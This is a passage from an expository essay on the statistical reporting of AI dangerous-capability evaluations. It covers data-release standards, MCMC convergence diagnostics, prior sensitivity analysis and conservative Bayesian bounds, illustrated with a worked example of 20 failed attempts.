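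An outcome table can even help an outsider spot possible bad questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes standard methods from educational testing that use a table of scores to measure each question's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how well it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. If weak AI models pass a question and strong ones fail it, the answer key may be wrong. The outsider can flag that question by its code but needs its text to check the answer.

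The position paper therefore argues that evaluators should release the questions, test conditions, responses and scores whenever this is legal and ethical. To show that this is feasible, it presents OpenEval, a repository with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 AI models to over 160,000 questions. The repository draws on widely used benchmarks, so it shows that a common format is workable but provides little evidence about secret tests.

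Some errors can be found only with the tasks or the transcripts. Suppose three of the seven tasks that the AI model always failed had a broken test environment, so that no model could have passed. The outcome table would show only a row of failures for each. Removing those three tasks would raise the success rate from 50% to 59%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance, describes real grading errors in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Agents that confidently and correctly solved a task looked overconfident because the answer key was wrong. When the researchers used only verified tasks, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success.

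*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, a developer can leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to a trusted independent reviewer, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that reviewer.

A reviewer's statement is only as informative as the work behind it. "We reviewed the evaluation" could mean that someone read a summary. A better statement would list the files the reviewer received, the result of rerunning the analysis with new seeds, and the number of transcripts checked. For example, a reviewer who checks the grading of 30 randomly chosen attempts and finds no mistakes has good but limited evidence. With a uniform prior on the grader's error rate, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about 9%, but errors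 at that rate can still overturn a borderline claim.

The reviewer's independence matters too. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks before release, has published reports on its assessments independently of the developers. Readers can give more weight to such a report than to a sentence the developer chose to print.

### What current standards ask for

The strongest wording on reproducibility comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) reports that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. But a developer could demonstrate reproducibility to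 a regulator in private, so this requirement doesn't guarantee that outsiders get the files needed to rerun the analysis.

The network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU advises third-party evaluators who adjust prompts or scoring rules between runs to document every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Including this record in a release would be useful, because a final script doesn't show the settings that the evaluator tried and abandoned. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it leaves most of the problems specific to agentic evaluations to other documents.

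STREAM is more specific. A report earns one point for each of the 28 criteria it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The criteria cover some things that BARG leaves out, such as the exact model version, the elicitation methods and the accuracy of the autograder. They also cover measures of uncertainty, the number of runs, and the results that would have falsified the report's conclusions. But no item in STREAM's summary checklist covers the prior, the likelihood, the analysis code or a table of attempts. A report on the 20 failed attempts could apparently get full marks even if readers couldn't use it to recalculate the 89.1%.

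STREAM also gives no credit for information outside the model report, so a developer gains no points for posting a well-organized repository. McCaslin and colleagues reasonably want readers to find all the evidence in one place. They also acknowledge that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication when the models, scaffolds or tests are private. STREAM works well as a companion to BARG, but it can't replace the release of code and data.

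In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, for comment. Researchers at Princeton University quote its advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and strongly endorse its treatment of transcript release as an emerging practice. They want NIST to go further and present transcripts as a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation of agents. When they analysed τ-bench transcripts, they found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model. Final accuracy scores would not have shown this.

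Of these documents, the NIST draft comes closest to recommending an outcome table, since item-level results make up most of such a table. However, its wording, "consider", is weak. For a claim that rests on a posterior, the final version could recommend releasing the analysis script and a table with one row per attempt.

### Contamination, security and cost

A serious objection to publishing test questions is contamination, which happens when the questions get into training data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, a new NIST testing programme prevents models from being exposed to the test data in advance. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that outsiders need question-level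 data to detect contamination. This is persuasive for benchmarks that are already public, but publishing the questions from a private test would destroy what makes it valuable, at least until the evaluator retires it.

Neither concern is a reason to withhold an outcome table. A developer can't train a model to answer a question using only a record that the model failed "task 17" four times out of ten.

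Security concerns require more judgement. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information about biological safety evaluations by how widely developers should share it. Under its tiers, analysis methods and public benchmark results can be public, in-depth evaluation methods should stay within trusted networks, and private datasets should be disclosed only privately. Analysis code, priors and posterior draws would seem to fit the public tier if tasks are identified only by codes. Labels for groups of tasks could still reveal which step of making a weapon an AI model handles well, so the evaluator should replace those with codes too. If even the pattern of scores is too revealing, the best remaining option is to share the materials only with a trusted reviewer.

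Cleaning up code, testing it on another computer and answering questions from strangers all take time. This objection to release is strongest for small evaluators and for developers' staff working to a release date. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers usually produce model reports on tight commercial schedules, and they designed STREAM to require little extra work.

Preparing the materials for release costs little compared with the evaluation itself. At $200 an attempt, 500 attempts cost $100,000. An outsider who doubts the analysis can often redo it on a laptop if the results are available, but would otherwise have to spend a similar sum to rerun the evaluation. Much of the preparation also helps the evaluators, because they can reuse a clean pipeline on the next AI model.

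An evaluator who can't release everything should start with the outcome table and the script, then add readable code, then the saved draws and a lockfile, and finally a container. A competent outsider can usually rebuild the software from a good description, but not results that the evaluator never released.

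## What convergence diagnostics show

Even with a complete report, a frozen plan, open model revisions and released files, a claim can still be wrong if the MCMC draws don't represent the posterior. All four approaches therefore need convergence diagnostics, which are statistics used to check the draws for signs of failure. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) explains that analysts need them because theory usually guarantees that a sampler will reach the posterior eventually, but rarely guarantees much about the draws from a finite run.

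### R-hat

R-hat compares several chains that start from different points. If they have all reached the posterior, they should agree on the mean and spread of every quantity. Suppose each chain has N draws of one quantity, such as the log-odds of success. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and V the variance of the chains' means. Then

R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + V/W).

Statisticians usually write this with the between-chain variance B, which is N × V.

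With 1,000 draws per chain and a within-chain variance W of 1, chain means with a variance of 0.02 give an R-hat of √(0.999 + 0.02), or 1.009. A variance of 0.2 gives 1.095, which is below the old limit of 1.1 but above the newer limit of 1.01.

The gap between those two results is larger than it looks. When W is 1, the mean of n independent draws has a variance of 1/n. If chains had 50 independent draws each, their means would have a variance of 0.02, and with five draws each the variance would be 0.2. An evaluator who accepts 1.095 may therefore be relying on 1,000-draw chains that each contain about as much information on the mean as five independent draws.

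The basic R-hat formula misses some convergence failures. If all the chains drift upwards together, their means and variances match and R-hat stays near 1. Software therefore splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so that a drift appears as a difference between them.

R-hat can also fail to detect a disagreement between chains when the posterior has a long tail, because a few extreme draws can inflate the within-chain variance W. For example, if an AI model passes every attempt at a task, true success rates of 99% and 99.99% fit the results almost equally well, and the posterior for the log-odds has a long upper tail. In one simulation, Vehtari and colleagues moved one of four chains well away from the others, and the ordinary R-hat stayed close to 1 because the distribution had infinite variance.

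Rank normalization prevents extreme outliers from distorting R-hat. The software pools the draws from all chains, ranks them from lowest to highest, and replaces each draw with the value a normal distribution would have at that rank. It then calculates R-hat from the new values.

A chain can also have the right centre but too little spread, for example because it never leaves the middle of the posterior. To detect this, the software repeats the calculation on each draw's distance from the median, a step known as folding. Vehtari and colleagues recommend reporting the larger of the two R-hats. Their simulations with normally distributed draws show how much the choice of limit matters:

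| Fault | What a limit of 1.01 detects | What a limit of 1.1 detects |
|---|---|---|
| All chains drift together | Drift that accounts for at least 2% of the variance | At least 30% |
| One chain has a different mean | A shift of at least a third of a standard deviation | At least one standard deviation |
| One chain is too narrow | A standard deviation below three-quarters of the others' | Below a quarter |

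Suppose the mean estimate of an AI model's average success rate is 50% in three chains and 54% in a fourth, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in each. The split R-hat is about 1.07, so under the old limit the evaluator would combine all four chains without investigating the disagreement.

### Effective sample size

Each MCMC draw usually resembles the one before it, so 8,000 draws contain less information than 8,000 independent ones. For the mean of a quantity, the effective sample size is

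ESS = (number of draws) / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)),

where ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring draws, ρ₂ the correlation between draws two steps apart, and so on. If the correlations are 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and onwards in the same proportion, they add up to 9. The divisor is 19, and 8,000 draws are worth about 421.

The same draws can have a high ESS for one summary and a low ESS for another. Bulk ESS describes how precisely the draws estimate the centre of the posterior. Tail ESS is the lower of the ESS values for the 5% and 95% quantiles. Capability claims often depend on the tails, because the ends of credible intervals and most danger thresholds lie there. Samplers also tend to explore the tails more slowly.

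Vehtari and colleagues also use the differences between chains when they calculate ESS. If chains get stuck on separate peaks of the posterior, this ESS falls to roughly the number of peaks found. An ESS calculated from a single chain could look adequate in the same situation.

### Divergences and the funnel

Luettgau and colleagues fit their models with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. NUTS treats the current parameter values as the position of a ball on a landscape, where low ground means high posterior probability. It gives the ball a random push, calculates its path in small steps and picks the next draw from that path. Where the ground curves too sharply for the step size, the calculated path moves far from the true one, and the software records a divergence.

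Hierarchical models tend to have regions that the sampler has trouble entering. Let τ be the standard deviation of the task effects, which measures how much tasks differ in difficulty. The sampler needs long steps when τ is large, because the effects can vary widely, but those steps overshoot when τ is near zero, because every effect must then lie very close to the group average. A plot of one task effect against the logarithm of τ looks like a funnel, and the sampler has trouble entering the neck.

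A Stan guide to diagnostic plots shows this with a small dataset on test preparation in eight schools. The first fit gave 124 divergences, all where τ was close to zero. The usual first response is to raise the target acceptance rate, which makes the sampler take smaller steps, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.999 still left 18 divergences. When Vehtari and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to the same data, the bulk and tail ESS for τ were only 67 and 82. In an AI evaluation, a sampler that missed the region where τ is close to zero would overestimate how much tasks differ, and the analysis would pool too little information between them.

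Rewriting the model often solves the problem. The centred version draws each task effect directly,

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ),

and the non-centred version draws a standardized effect and then rescales it:

ηⱼ ~ Normal(0, 1), θⱼ = μ + τηⱼ.

Both versions describe the same statistical model and have the same posterior for θⱼ. But the sampler now explores ηⱼ, whose prior doesn't depend on τ, so the funnel largely disappears. In the eight-schools example, Vehtari and colleagues saw no divergences with this version, and every R-hat and ESS value met their limits.

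The non-centred version isn't always better. If each task has plenty of data, the results determine θⱼ precisely, which creates a new dependence because ηⱼ then has to change whenever τ does. Agentic evaluations with few attempts per task should usually benefit from non-centring. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for complex models, although the printed formula for their first analysis applies it only to the overall mean and leaves the two domain effects centred. Centring those effects probably did no harm, because each domain had more than a thousand items.

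**Energy.** The random push at the start of each path also changes the ball's total energy. If these changes are small compared with the range of energies in the posterior, the chain moves slowly between the centre and the tails. The Bayesian fraction of missing information (BFMI) compares the two, and a low value suggests that the chain has explored the posterior poorly.

Divergences and BFMI can reveal failures that R-hat and ESS miss. In one test, Vehtari and colleagues ran the centred eight-schools model for 400,000 iterations per chain, discarded the first half and kept every 200th draw of the rest. R-hat and ESS looked fine, but the posterior mean was more than three standard deviations from the non-centred version's estimate. All four chains had failed in the same way to explore the neck of the posterior, so they gave similar but wrong estimates. Several divergences and a low BFMI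 still indicated a problem.

### Where the limits come from

Limits for convergence diagnostics vary between tools. *AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a sampler from a plain-English description and then tests it. The table compares that system's limits with three others.

| Source | R-hat | ESS | Divergences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehtari and colleagues | Below 1.01 | Above 400 | A sign of trouble, with no numerical limit |
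| HiBayES software defaults | Below 1.01 | Bulk and tail above 1,000 | None allowed |
| HiBayES paper by Luettgau and colleagues | "Close to 1" | At least the number of draws per chain, such as 4,000 | Very few, ideally none |
| Zou and colleagues | Below 1.05 | A warning below 1% of the draws; failure if still below 0.5% after a longer run | No check |

The old R-hat limit of 1.1 came from the idea that running the chains longer would gain little once R-hat was this low. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) still gives it as the usual limit. Vehtari and colleagues reject the reasoning behind it because, early in a run, all the chains can move towards the centre of the posterior and only later spread out again, so R-hat can dip below 1.1 long before the chains converge. They found that this happens much less often with a limit of 1.01.

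Vehtari and colleagues recommend a total ESS of at least 400 because R-hat and ESS are themselves estimates and need enough data to be reliable. The figure assumes four chains, each split in half, with at least 50 effective draws in each half. A precise posterior summary may need far more.

The HiBayES documentation lists its defaults without justifying them. A stricter ESS limit is sensible for a tool whose users report interval endpoints and threshold probabilities, but 1,000 is a round number. The software is stricter than the HiBayES paper on R-hat and divergences, but more lenient on ESS. If analysts write only "we followed HiBayES", readers can't tell which standard they used or whether they changed any defaults, all of which can be edited in the configuration file.

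Zou and colleagues use their limit of 1.05 to screen newly written code on simulated data, not to certify a final result, for which it would be too loose. With two chains, a sampler could pass with a warning on about 40 effective draws.

These thresholds are approximate. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) calls the R-hat cutoffs of 1.1 and 1.01 "somewhat arbitrary". *NFDiag* (2026), which proposes a diagnostic for models with many unknowns, warns that an R-hat of 1.01 or an ESS of 1,000 may indicate weaker convergence in such models than in small ones. This warning is relevant to analyses like the GAIA one, which has 165 task effects.

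### How precise a threshold claim has to be

A run can pass all these checks and still be too short to settle a claim. If a share p of the draws puts the success rate below 10%, the Monte Carlo standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/ESS).

Vehtari and colleagues recommend an effective sample size (ESS) of at least 400. At that minimum, the 95.3% probability after 28 straight failures has a Monte Carlo standard error of √(0.953 × 0.047/400), or about 1.1 percentage points, so about 39% of sampler runs would put the probability below the 95% threshold.

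An ESS of about 20,000 reduces the error to 0.15 points, which is half the distance to the threshold, and reduces the share of runs that fall below the threshold to about 3%. The default settings in the HiBayES paper produce 8,000 to 16,000 draws in total. Even if all those draws were independent, the error would be 0.17 to 0.24 points, so a claim this close to the threshold needs longer chains.

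Most claims need far fewer effective draws. If the posterior probability were 97%, an ESS of about 300 would make the Monte Carlo error half the distance to the threshold, although the evaluator would still want 400 to trust the diagnostics. A plan can therefore set a rule instead of a fixed number, such as running the chains until the estimate is at least two Monte Carlo errors from the threshold, up to a stated maximum. The rule should use the ESS for the share of success-rate draws below 10%, which can differ from the bulk ESS of the success rate.

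The ends of credible intervals have Monte Carlo error too. After 28 failures, 95% of the posterior lies below a success rate of 9.8%. Vehtari and colleagues give a way to estimate the error in such a figure:

1. Calculate the ESS for the share of draws below the estimated value.
2. Use that ESS to find a plausible range for the true share. With an ESS of 400, a 90% range for the 95% share is about 92.8% to 96.5%.
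3. Sort the draws and read off the success rates at those two shares.

Here the range is about 8.7% to 10.9%. An evaluator with 400 effective draws who reports an upper limit of 9.8% can't tell whether the exact limit is above or below the danger line.

### What to report

A reader needs the sampler's settings, its worst results and an account of anything that went wrong. For a hierarchical analysis of the dangerous tasks, an adequate statement could be as short as this invented one:

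> We ran NUTS in NumPyro with four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up draws and 10,000 retained draws, using a target acceptance rate of 0.95 and seed 2026. There were no divergences, and the lowest BFMI was 0.81. The spread between tasks had the worst R-hat (1.002), the lowest bulk ESS (9,400) and the lowest tail ESS (7,800). The posterior probability of the claim was 95.3%, with an ESS of 21,000 and a Monte Carlo error of 0.15 percentage points. An earlier centred fit gave 61 divergences, so we replaced it with a non-centred one.

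The worst values matter because averages can hide a failure. *NFDiag* counts chains as converged when the mean of all the R-hats is below 1.01. If 199 unknowns have an R-hat of 1.000 and the spread between tasks has an R-hat of 1.5, the mean is 1.0025. The chains would pass even though they disagree badly about the spread, which controls how much the model pools information across tasks.

Reporting the range of effective sample sizes (ESS) is also informative. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) reports ESS values from 1,589 to 201,186 and names the extra sampling methods used for the parameters that mixed slowly. The highest value is more than 100 times the lowest, so reporting only the highest would be misleading.

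The report should list the quantities the diagnostics cover. *Convergence fragility in probit Bayesian kernel machine regression* (2026) applies limits of 1.01 and 400 to six named quantities. It also explains that one parameter has no R-hat because the model fixes its value.

Evaluators should also run convergence diagnostics on derived quantities, such as the difference between two AI models or the average success rate across tasks. Estimates of these can be unreliable even when every parameter passes. In an example from Vehtari and colleagues, all the parameters met the diagnostic limits, but a derived quantity had no finite mean, so its average remained unstable however long the chains ran.

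Evaluators should report where divergences occurred as well as how many there were. A few scattered across the posterior may be false alarms, and a smaller step size often removes them. A cluster where τ is near zero suggests that the sampler is missing part of the posterior. The report should also state what the evaluator changed in response and whether that changed the claim. Rerunning with new seeds until the warnings stop does not fix the problem, and setting a limit on retries in advance helps prevent this practice.

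### What the diagnostics cannot detect

R-hat can't detect a peak that every chain missed. It compares the chains only with one another, never with the posterior, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* points out. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* gives an example in which every chain explores the same one of several peaks and R-hat settles below the usual limits. If 20% of starting points lead to a second peak, four chains would all miss it in 41% of runs (0.8⁴), and ten chains would all miss it in 11%. More chains and widely spread starting points make this less likely but can't rule it out. Evaluators should be especially careful with mixture models, such as one that sorts tasks into three kinds, because they often have several peaks.

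*Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) studies samplers that propose each new value without regard to the current one. It proves that, for these samplers, R-hat can indicate convergence with high probability when the estimate is still wrong. NUTS works differently, so the proof doesn't show how often the HiBayES diagnostics fail. But the paper also concludes that no diagnostic based only on a sampler's output is reliable in general.

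Convergence diagnostics don't detect a wrong statistical model, because a sampler can explore the posterior of a badly fitting model perfectly. Only checks against the data will reveal the poor fit.

Chains can converge normally on the wrong posterior because of a coding error, such as loading every row twice. This risk grows when language models write the code. Zou and colleagues switched off their validation steps and had a language model generate 80 samplers for 16 statistical models. Only 43 passed a later check for implementation errors, many of which were of a kind that lets code run normally but give wrong answers. Of those 43 samplers, 28 also passed the tests on simulated data. Zou and colleagues warn that even their full validation can miss silent errors, and they advise checking a generated sampler against an established program before using it for a confirmatory analysis.

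In their own experiments, they ran one chain from the generated sampler and one from an existing program on the same data, then calculated R-hat across the two chains. If either program has a mistake that shifts the posterior, the chains should disagree. An existing program was available for 133 statistical models, and the typical worst R-hat was at most 1.01 for all but one of them. An evaluator could do the same by writing the model separately in Stan and NumPyro, preferably with a different person writing each version so that they don't both misread the plan in the same way.

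Agreement between programs doesn't guarantee that their answer is right. For one of the epidemic models that Zou and colleagues tested, the typical worst R-hat between the two programs was 1.002, yet the 95% intervals from both contained the true values only 58% of the time.

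## How far the prior decides the claim

Convergence diagnostics help an evaluator judge whether the draws represent the posterior, but the posterior depends on the choice of prior. That choice can determine whether the analysis supports the claim when there are only 20 attempts, though it rarely matters with thousands.

After 20 failures in the running example, the uniform prior gives an 89.1% probability that the success rate θ is below 10%, short of the required 95%. Suppose the evaluator had used Beta(1, 9) instead, which has a mean of 10%. The posterior is then Beta(1, 29), and

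P(θ < 0.1) = 1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 0.953.

With a Beta(1, 9) prior, the claim passes on the same data. Starting from that prior is equivalent to starting from a uniform prior and adding eight failures that nobody observed. This matters for safety because a model whose true success rate is exactly 10% fails 20 times in a row, and so passes, in 12.2% of evaluations.

### Finding the tipping point

With a Beta(1, b) prior, 20 failures give a probability of 1 − 0.9^(b + 20). This exceeds 95% when

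b + 20 > ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4,

so the claim passes once b is above about 8.4. That value is the tipping point. A prior with b = 8.4 has a mean of 10.6% and puts 59% of its probability on success rates below 10% before the first attempt. Readers can ask themselves whether they would have been that confident.

The tipping point holds only for priors of the form Beta(1, b). Priors with other shapes can behave quite differently:

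| Prior | Mean | Probability below 10% before testing | Probability below 10% after 20 failures | Straight failures needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 20.5% | 96.1% | 18 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 61.3% | 95.3% | 20 |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 10% | 89.1% | 28 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 22.5% | 80.1% | 37 |

The mean of a prior is a poor guide to its effect. Beta(½, ½) and the uniform prior both have a mean of 50%, but the claim passes under only one of them. The prior probability of the claim is also a poor guide. Beta(½, ½) and Beta(2, 8) give the claim similar prior probabilities, but the posterior probabilities differ by 16 percentage points. They differ because the two priors give different weight to success rates very close to zero, which make a run of failures most likely. Beta(½, ½) puts 6.4% of its probability on rates below 1%, compared with 0.3% for Beta(2,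 8).

### What BARG requires

Kruschke devotes step 5 of BARG to sensitivity analysis, and the checks he asks for depend on the kind of prior. An analyst who meant the prior to be vague should show that other vague priors give similar results. In the running example, the uniform prior and Beta(½, ½) are both common vague choices, but they lead to different conclusions about the claim. An analyst who based the prior on earlier research should show the result under a vague prior or under a range of differently informed ones. An analyst who used a default prior should vary its settings and consider whether the resulting priors make sense for the application.

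The report should also say whether any decision depends on the choice of prior, and include a table of the central estimate and credible interval under each one. After 20 failures, 95% of the posterior lies below a success rate of 13.3% with the uniform prior and below 9.8% with Beta(1, 9). Readers can see from these two figures that the evidence is similar and that the danger line happens to fall between them.

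Hypothesis tests need separate treatment because the same prior can have the opposite effect on them. When the evaluator tested whether the model can never do the task (θ = 0) against a uniform alternative, the Bayes factor was 21. If the alternative is Beta(1, 9), the average probability of 20 failures rises from 1/21 to 9/29, and the Bayes factor drops to 3.2. To reach a 95% posterior probability, a reader would have to start with at least 85.5% confidence that the model can never do the task, up from 47.5%. Whether Beta(1, 9) is a cautious prior therefore depends on the claim, since it makes it easier to claim a success rate below 10% and harder to claim that the model has no ability.

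Analysts cannot try every alternative prior for larger models. Kruschke's film-rating example has 27 constants in its priors, and trying three values for each would mean 7.6 trillion combinations. He asks analysts to pick the changes that matter in theory or that would answer a reasonable sceptic.

### Simulating data from the prior

A prior predictive check helps the analyst choose a prior before any results arrive. The analyst draws a success rate from the prior, simulates an evaluation with it, repeats this many times and judges whether the simulated results look plausible. Kruschke recommends the check even for broad priors.

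Under the uniform prior, every total from 0 to 20 successes is equally likely, so the model succeeds on more than half of its attempts in 48% of simulated evaluations. Under Beta(1, 9) that happens in 0.5% of them, and the model fails every attempt in 31%. If similar models have almost always failed the task, the uniform prior looks badly wrong.

A prior predictive check can rule out an implausible prior, but it often gives no reason to prefer one reasonable prior over another. In 20 attempts, Beta(2, 8) implies an average of four successes and Beta(1, 9) implies an average of two. An expert on the task might find both believable, but the claim holds under only one of them.

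### Priors on how much groups differ

In a hierarchical model, the prior on the spread between tasks or domains may have more influence than any prior on a success rate. That spread controls the amount of partial pooling.

Suppose that, in their first analysis of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Luettgau and colleagues had fixed the spread between domains at 0.1 in log-odds, the scale of their half-normal prior. A domain with n items and a success rate of p would then get roughly this much weight on its own results:

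n p(1 − p) / [n p(1 − p) + 1/0.1²].

At a success rate of 84%, a domain's own results have about 90% of the weight if it has 6,768 items, as the reasoning domain did, and about 1% if it has 10. The group average has the rest, and the two weights are equal at roughly 740 items.

This is an approximation, because the HiBayES model estimates the spread along with its other parameters. With thousands of items, estimating the spread makes a large difference. The domain success rates of 47% and 84% are about 1.8 apart in log-odds, and a rough calculation puts the estimated spread near 0.35. The prior gave a spread that large only about a 1 in 2,000 chance, but the data outweighed the prior.

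Ten attempts in a new domain can be too few to outweigh the prior. Suppose an AI model succeeds 5% of the time on average across many dangerous domains, then succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts in a new one. If the spread between domains is set at 0.1, the estimate for the new domain rises only from 5.0% to 5.2%, and the claim that the model succeeds there less than 10% of the time is almost certain to pass. Estimating the spread under the same half-normal prior hardly helps, because ten attempts in one domain provide too little information to raise it. The claim would fail only if the spread were above about 0.3.

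An evaluator could spot this problem by simulating from the prior. With an average of 5% and a spread of 0.1, 95% of domains have success rates between 4.2% and 6.0%. With a spread of 0.3, the range is 2.8% to 8.7%. The evaluator would need good evidence to justify assuming that dangerous domains are as alike as the narrower range implies.

The prior on the concentration φ in the GAIA analysis's beta-binomial model is a similar choice. For an average success rate of 50%, success rates cluster near both 0% and 100% only when φ is below 2. The prior has a mean of 10 and puts 18% probability on values below 2. That analysis had 11,650 observations to correct a poorly chosen prior, but a small evaluation that used the same prior would not have that much data.

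Luettgau and colleagues answer the charge of subjectivity by pointing out that a Bayesian analyst states the prior openly, so other researchers can criticize it. This is an advantage, but most readers can't tell from a stated prior of HalfNormal(0.1) how the results would change under HalfNormal(0.5), and the worked examples in the paper use a single set of priors for each statistical model.

### Making the prior slightly stronger or weaker

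Refitting a hierarchical model under many priors takes time. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose a cheaper test. They raise the prior density to a power α, which strengthens the prior when α is above 1 and weakens it when α is below 1. A beta prior stays a beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(α(a − 1) + 1, α(b − 1) + 1).

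With α = 2, the Beta(1, 9) prior becomes Beta(1, 17), and 20 failures give a probability of 98.0%. With α = ½, it becomes Beta(1, 5), the probability is 92.8%, and the claim fails. The claim fails whenever α is below 0.93, so weakening the prior by about 7% is enough to overturn it.

The method needs no new MCMC run if α stays close to 1. The software keeps the existing posterior draws and weights each one by p(θ)^(α − 1), where p(θ) is the prior density at that draw. It warns the user when the weights become too uneven to trust.

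Kallioinen and colleagues then measure how far the posterior moves, on a scale from 0 to 1, as α doubles. They treat 0.05 as a sign of sensitivity. For a normal posterior, that corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations. They do the same for the likelihood, where raising α resembles adding observations, and compare the two:

- If only the likelihood matters, the data dominate, which is what most analysts hope for with a default prior.
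- If the prior matters and the likelihood matters much less, the data contain little information about that quantity.
- If both matter, the prior and the data may be in conflict.

In one of their examples, which closely resembles the 20 failures, a researcher believes that an event occurs about once in 1,000 cases and then observes 100 cases without it. Because all 100 cases have the same outcome, the choice of prior directly affects the answer.

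For 20 failures with a Beta(1, 9) prior, an approximate calculation gives a sensitivity of 0.11 for the prior and 0.29 for the likelihood. Both are above 0.05, but the prior and likelihood do not conflict, because strengthening either one lowers the estimated success rate. Evaluators should therefore check the direction of each change as well as its size.

Power-scaling can catch mistakes that a prior predictive check misses. Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from 13 measurements and gave every coefficient the same normal prior, which had seemed reasonable in preliminary prior predictive checks. Power-scaling flagged the coefficient for wrist circumference. Wrists vary much less than waists, so a prior that was vague for the other coefficients was informative for that one. When they rescaled the priors to the data, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86. The HiBayES comparison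 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o is worth testing the same way, because it uses the same half-normal prior, with a scale of 0.1, for the spread between AI models, between domains and between subdomains.

Power-scaling cannot detect sensitivity to a uniform prior, because raising a constant to a power leaves it constant. An evaluator who used the uniform prior after 20 failures would get no warning, even though the claim passes under Beta(½, ½). Power-scaling also can't shift a prior without changing its shape, so the absence of a warning doesn't show that the result is robust.

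In a hierarchical model, the evaluator should scale only the top-level priors, such as the half-normal prior on the spread. Scaling the distribution of domain effects too would change those effects twice, possibly in opposite directions. The evaluator should also run the test on the quantity the claim is about. In the first HiBayES example, a rough calculation suggests that doubling α would lower the estimated spread from about 0.35 to 0.29 but leave the success rates for coding and reasoning almost unchanged.

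Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting priors until the sensitivity warnings stop. They changed the body-fat priors because these were unintentionally informative. Changing a prior after seeing the sensitivity might not be appropriate if the analyst had deliberately based it on real knowledge.

### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior consistent with what the assessor is willing to state, whereas a sensitivity analysis covers only the few priors the analyst thought of. It reports the lowest probability that any of those priors assigns to the claim. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes this worst case as the most conservative set of beliefs that fits the assessor's prior knowledge. The method comes from research on safety-critical software. *Demonstrating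 Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relates it to robust Bayesian analysis, the general study of how results change with the inputs.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply the method to self-driving cars. They argue that a complete prior usually requires assumptions beyond what the assessor knows, and that these assumptions are risky when testing produces few or no failures. They instead ask the assessor for a much simpler belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target.

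The same approach works for dangerous capabilities if a success by the AI model takes the place of a failure by the car. Let g be the evaluator's prior probability that the success rate is at most 1%. The least favourable prior for the claim follows in two steps:

1. Place all of g at exactly 1%. Of the rates up to 1%, this one makes a run of failures least likely, so the claim gains the least from the data.
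2. Place the remaining probability, 1 − g, just above 10%. Of the rates that would make the claim false, these make a run of failures most likely, so the data do the least to rule them out.

Each failure then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1. After n failures the odds are at least

g/(1 − g) × 1.1^n,

and a 95% probability requires odds of 19. Twenty failures multiply the odds by 6.7, so the claim passes only if g is at least 74%. If g is 50%, the evaluator can guarantee a probability of only 87.1% and needs 31 failures in total. If g is 10%, the evaluator needs 54 failures, and if g is 90%, just 8.

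The Beta(1, 9) prior gives an 8.6% probability to success rates of 1% or less. An evaluator who could defend that figure but nothing else about the prior could guarantee only a 39% probability for the claim after 20 failures, not 95.3%. The difference comes from the prior's exact shape, which few people could justify in detail.

The conservative approach can require more or less testing than standard non-Bayesian methods, depending on the prior. Zhao and colleagues compare it with a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which used standard methods. The RAND method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver. Under the conservative approach, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476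 million.

The method can never support a claim stronger than the target in the stated belief, however long the testing goes on. Its result is a lower bound and not a best estimate, because nobody believes that all the remaining probability lies just above the danger line. The worst case also depends on the quantity of interest. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who uses the least favourable prior for one quantity to assess another will err on the optimistic side. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst case for the probability that software will run without failure in future. An evaluator would need a similar result to claim that a model will fail its next 100 attempts.

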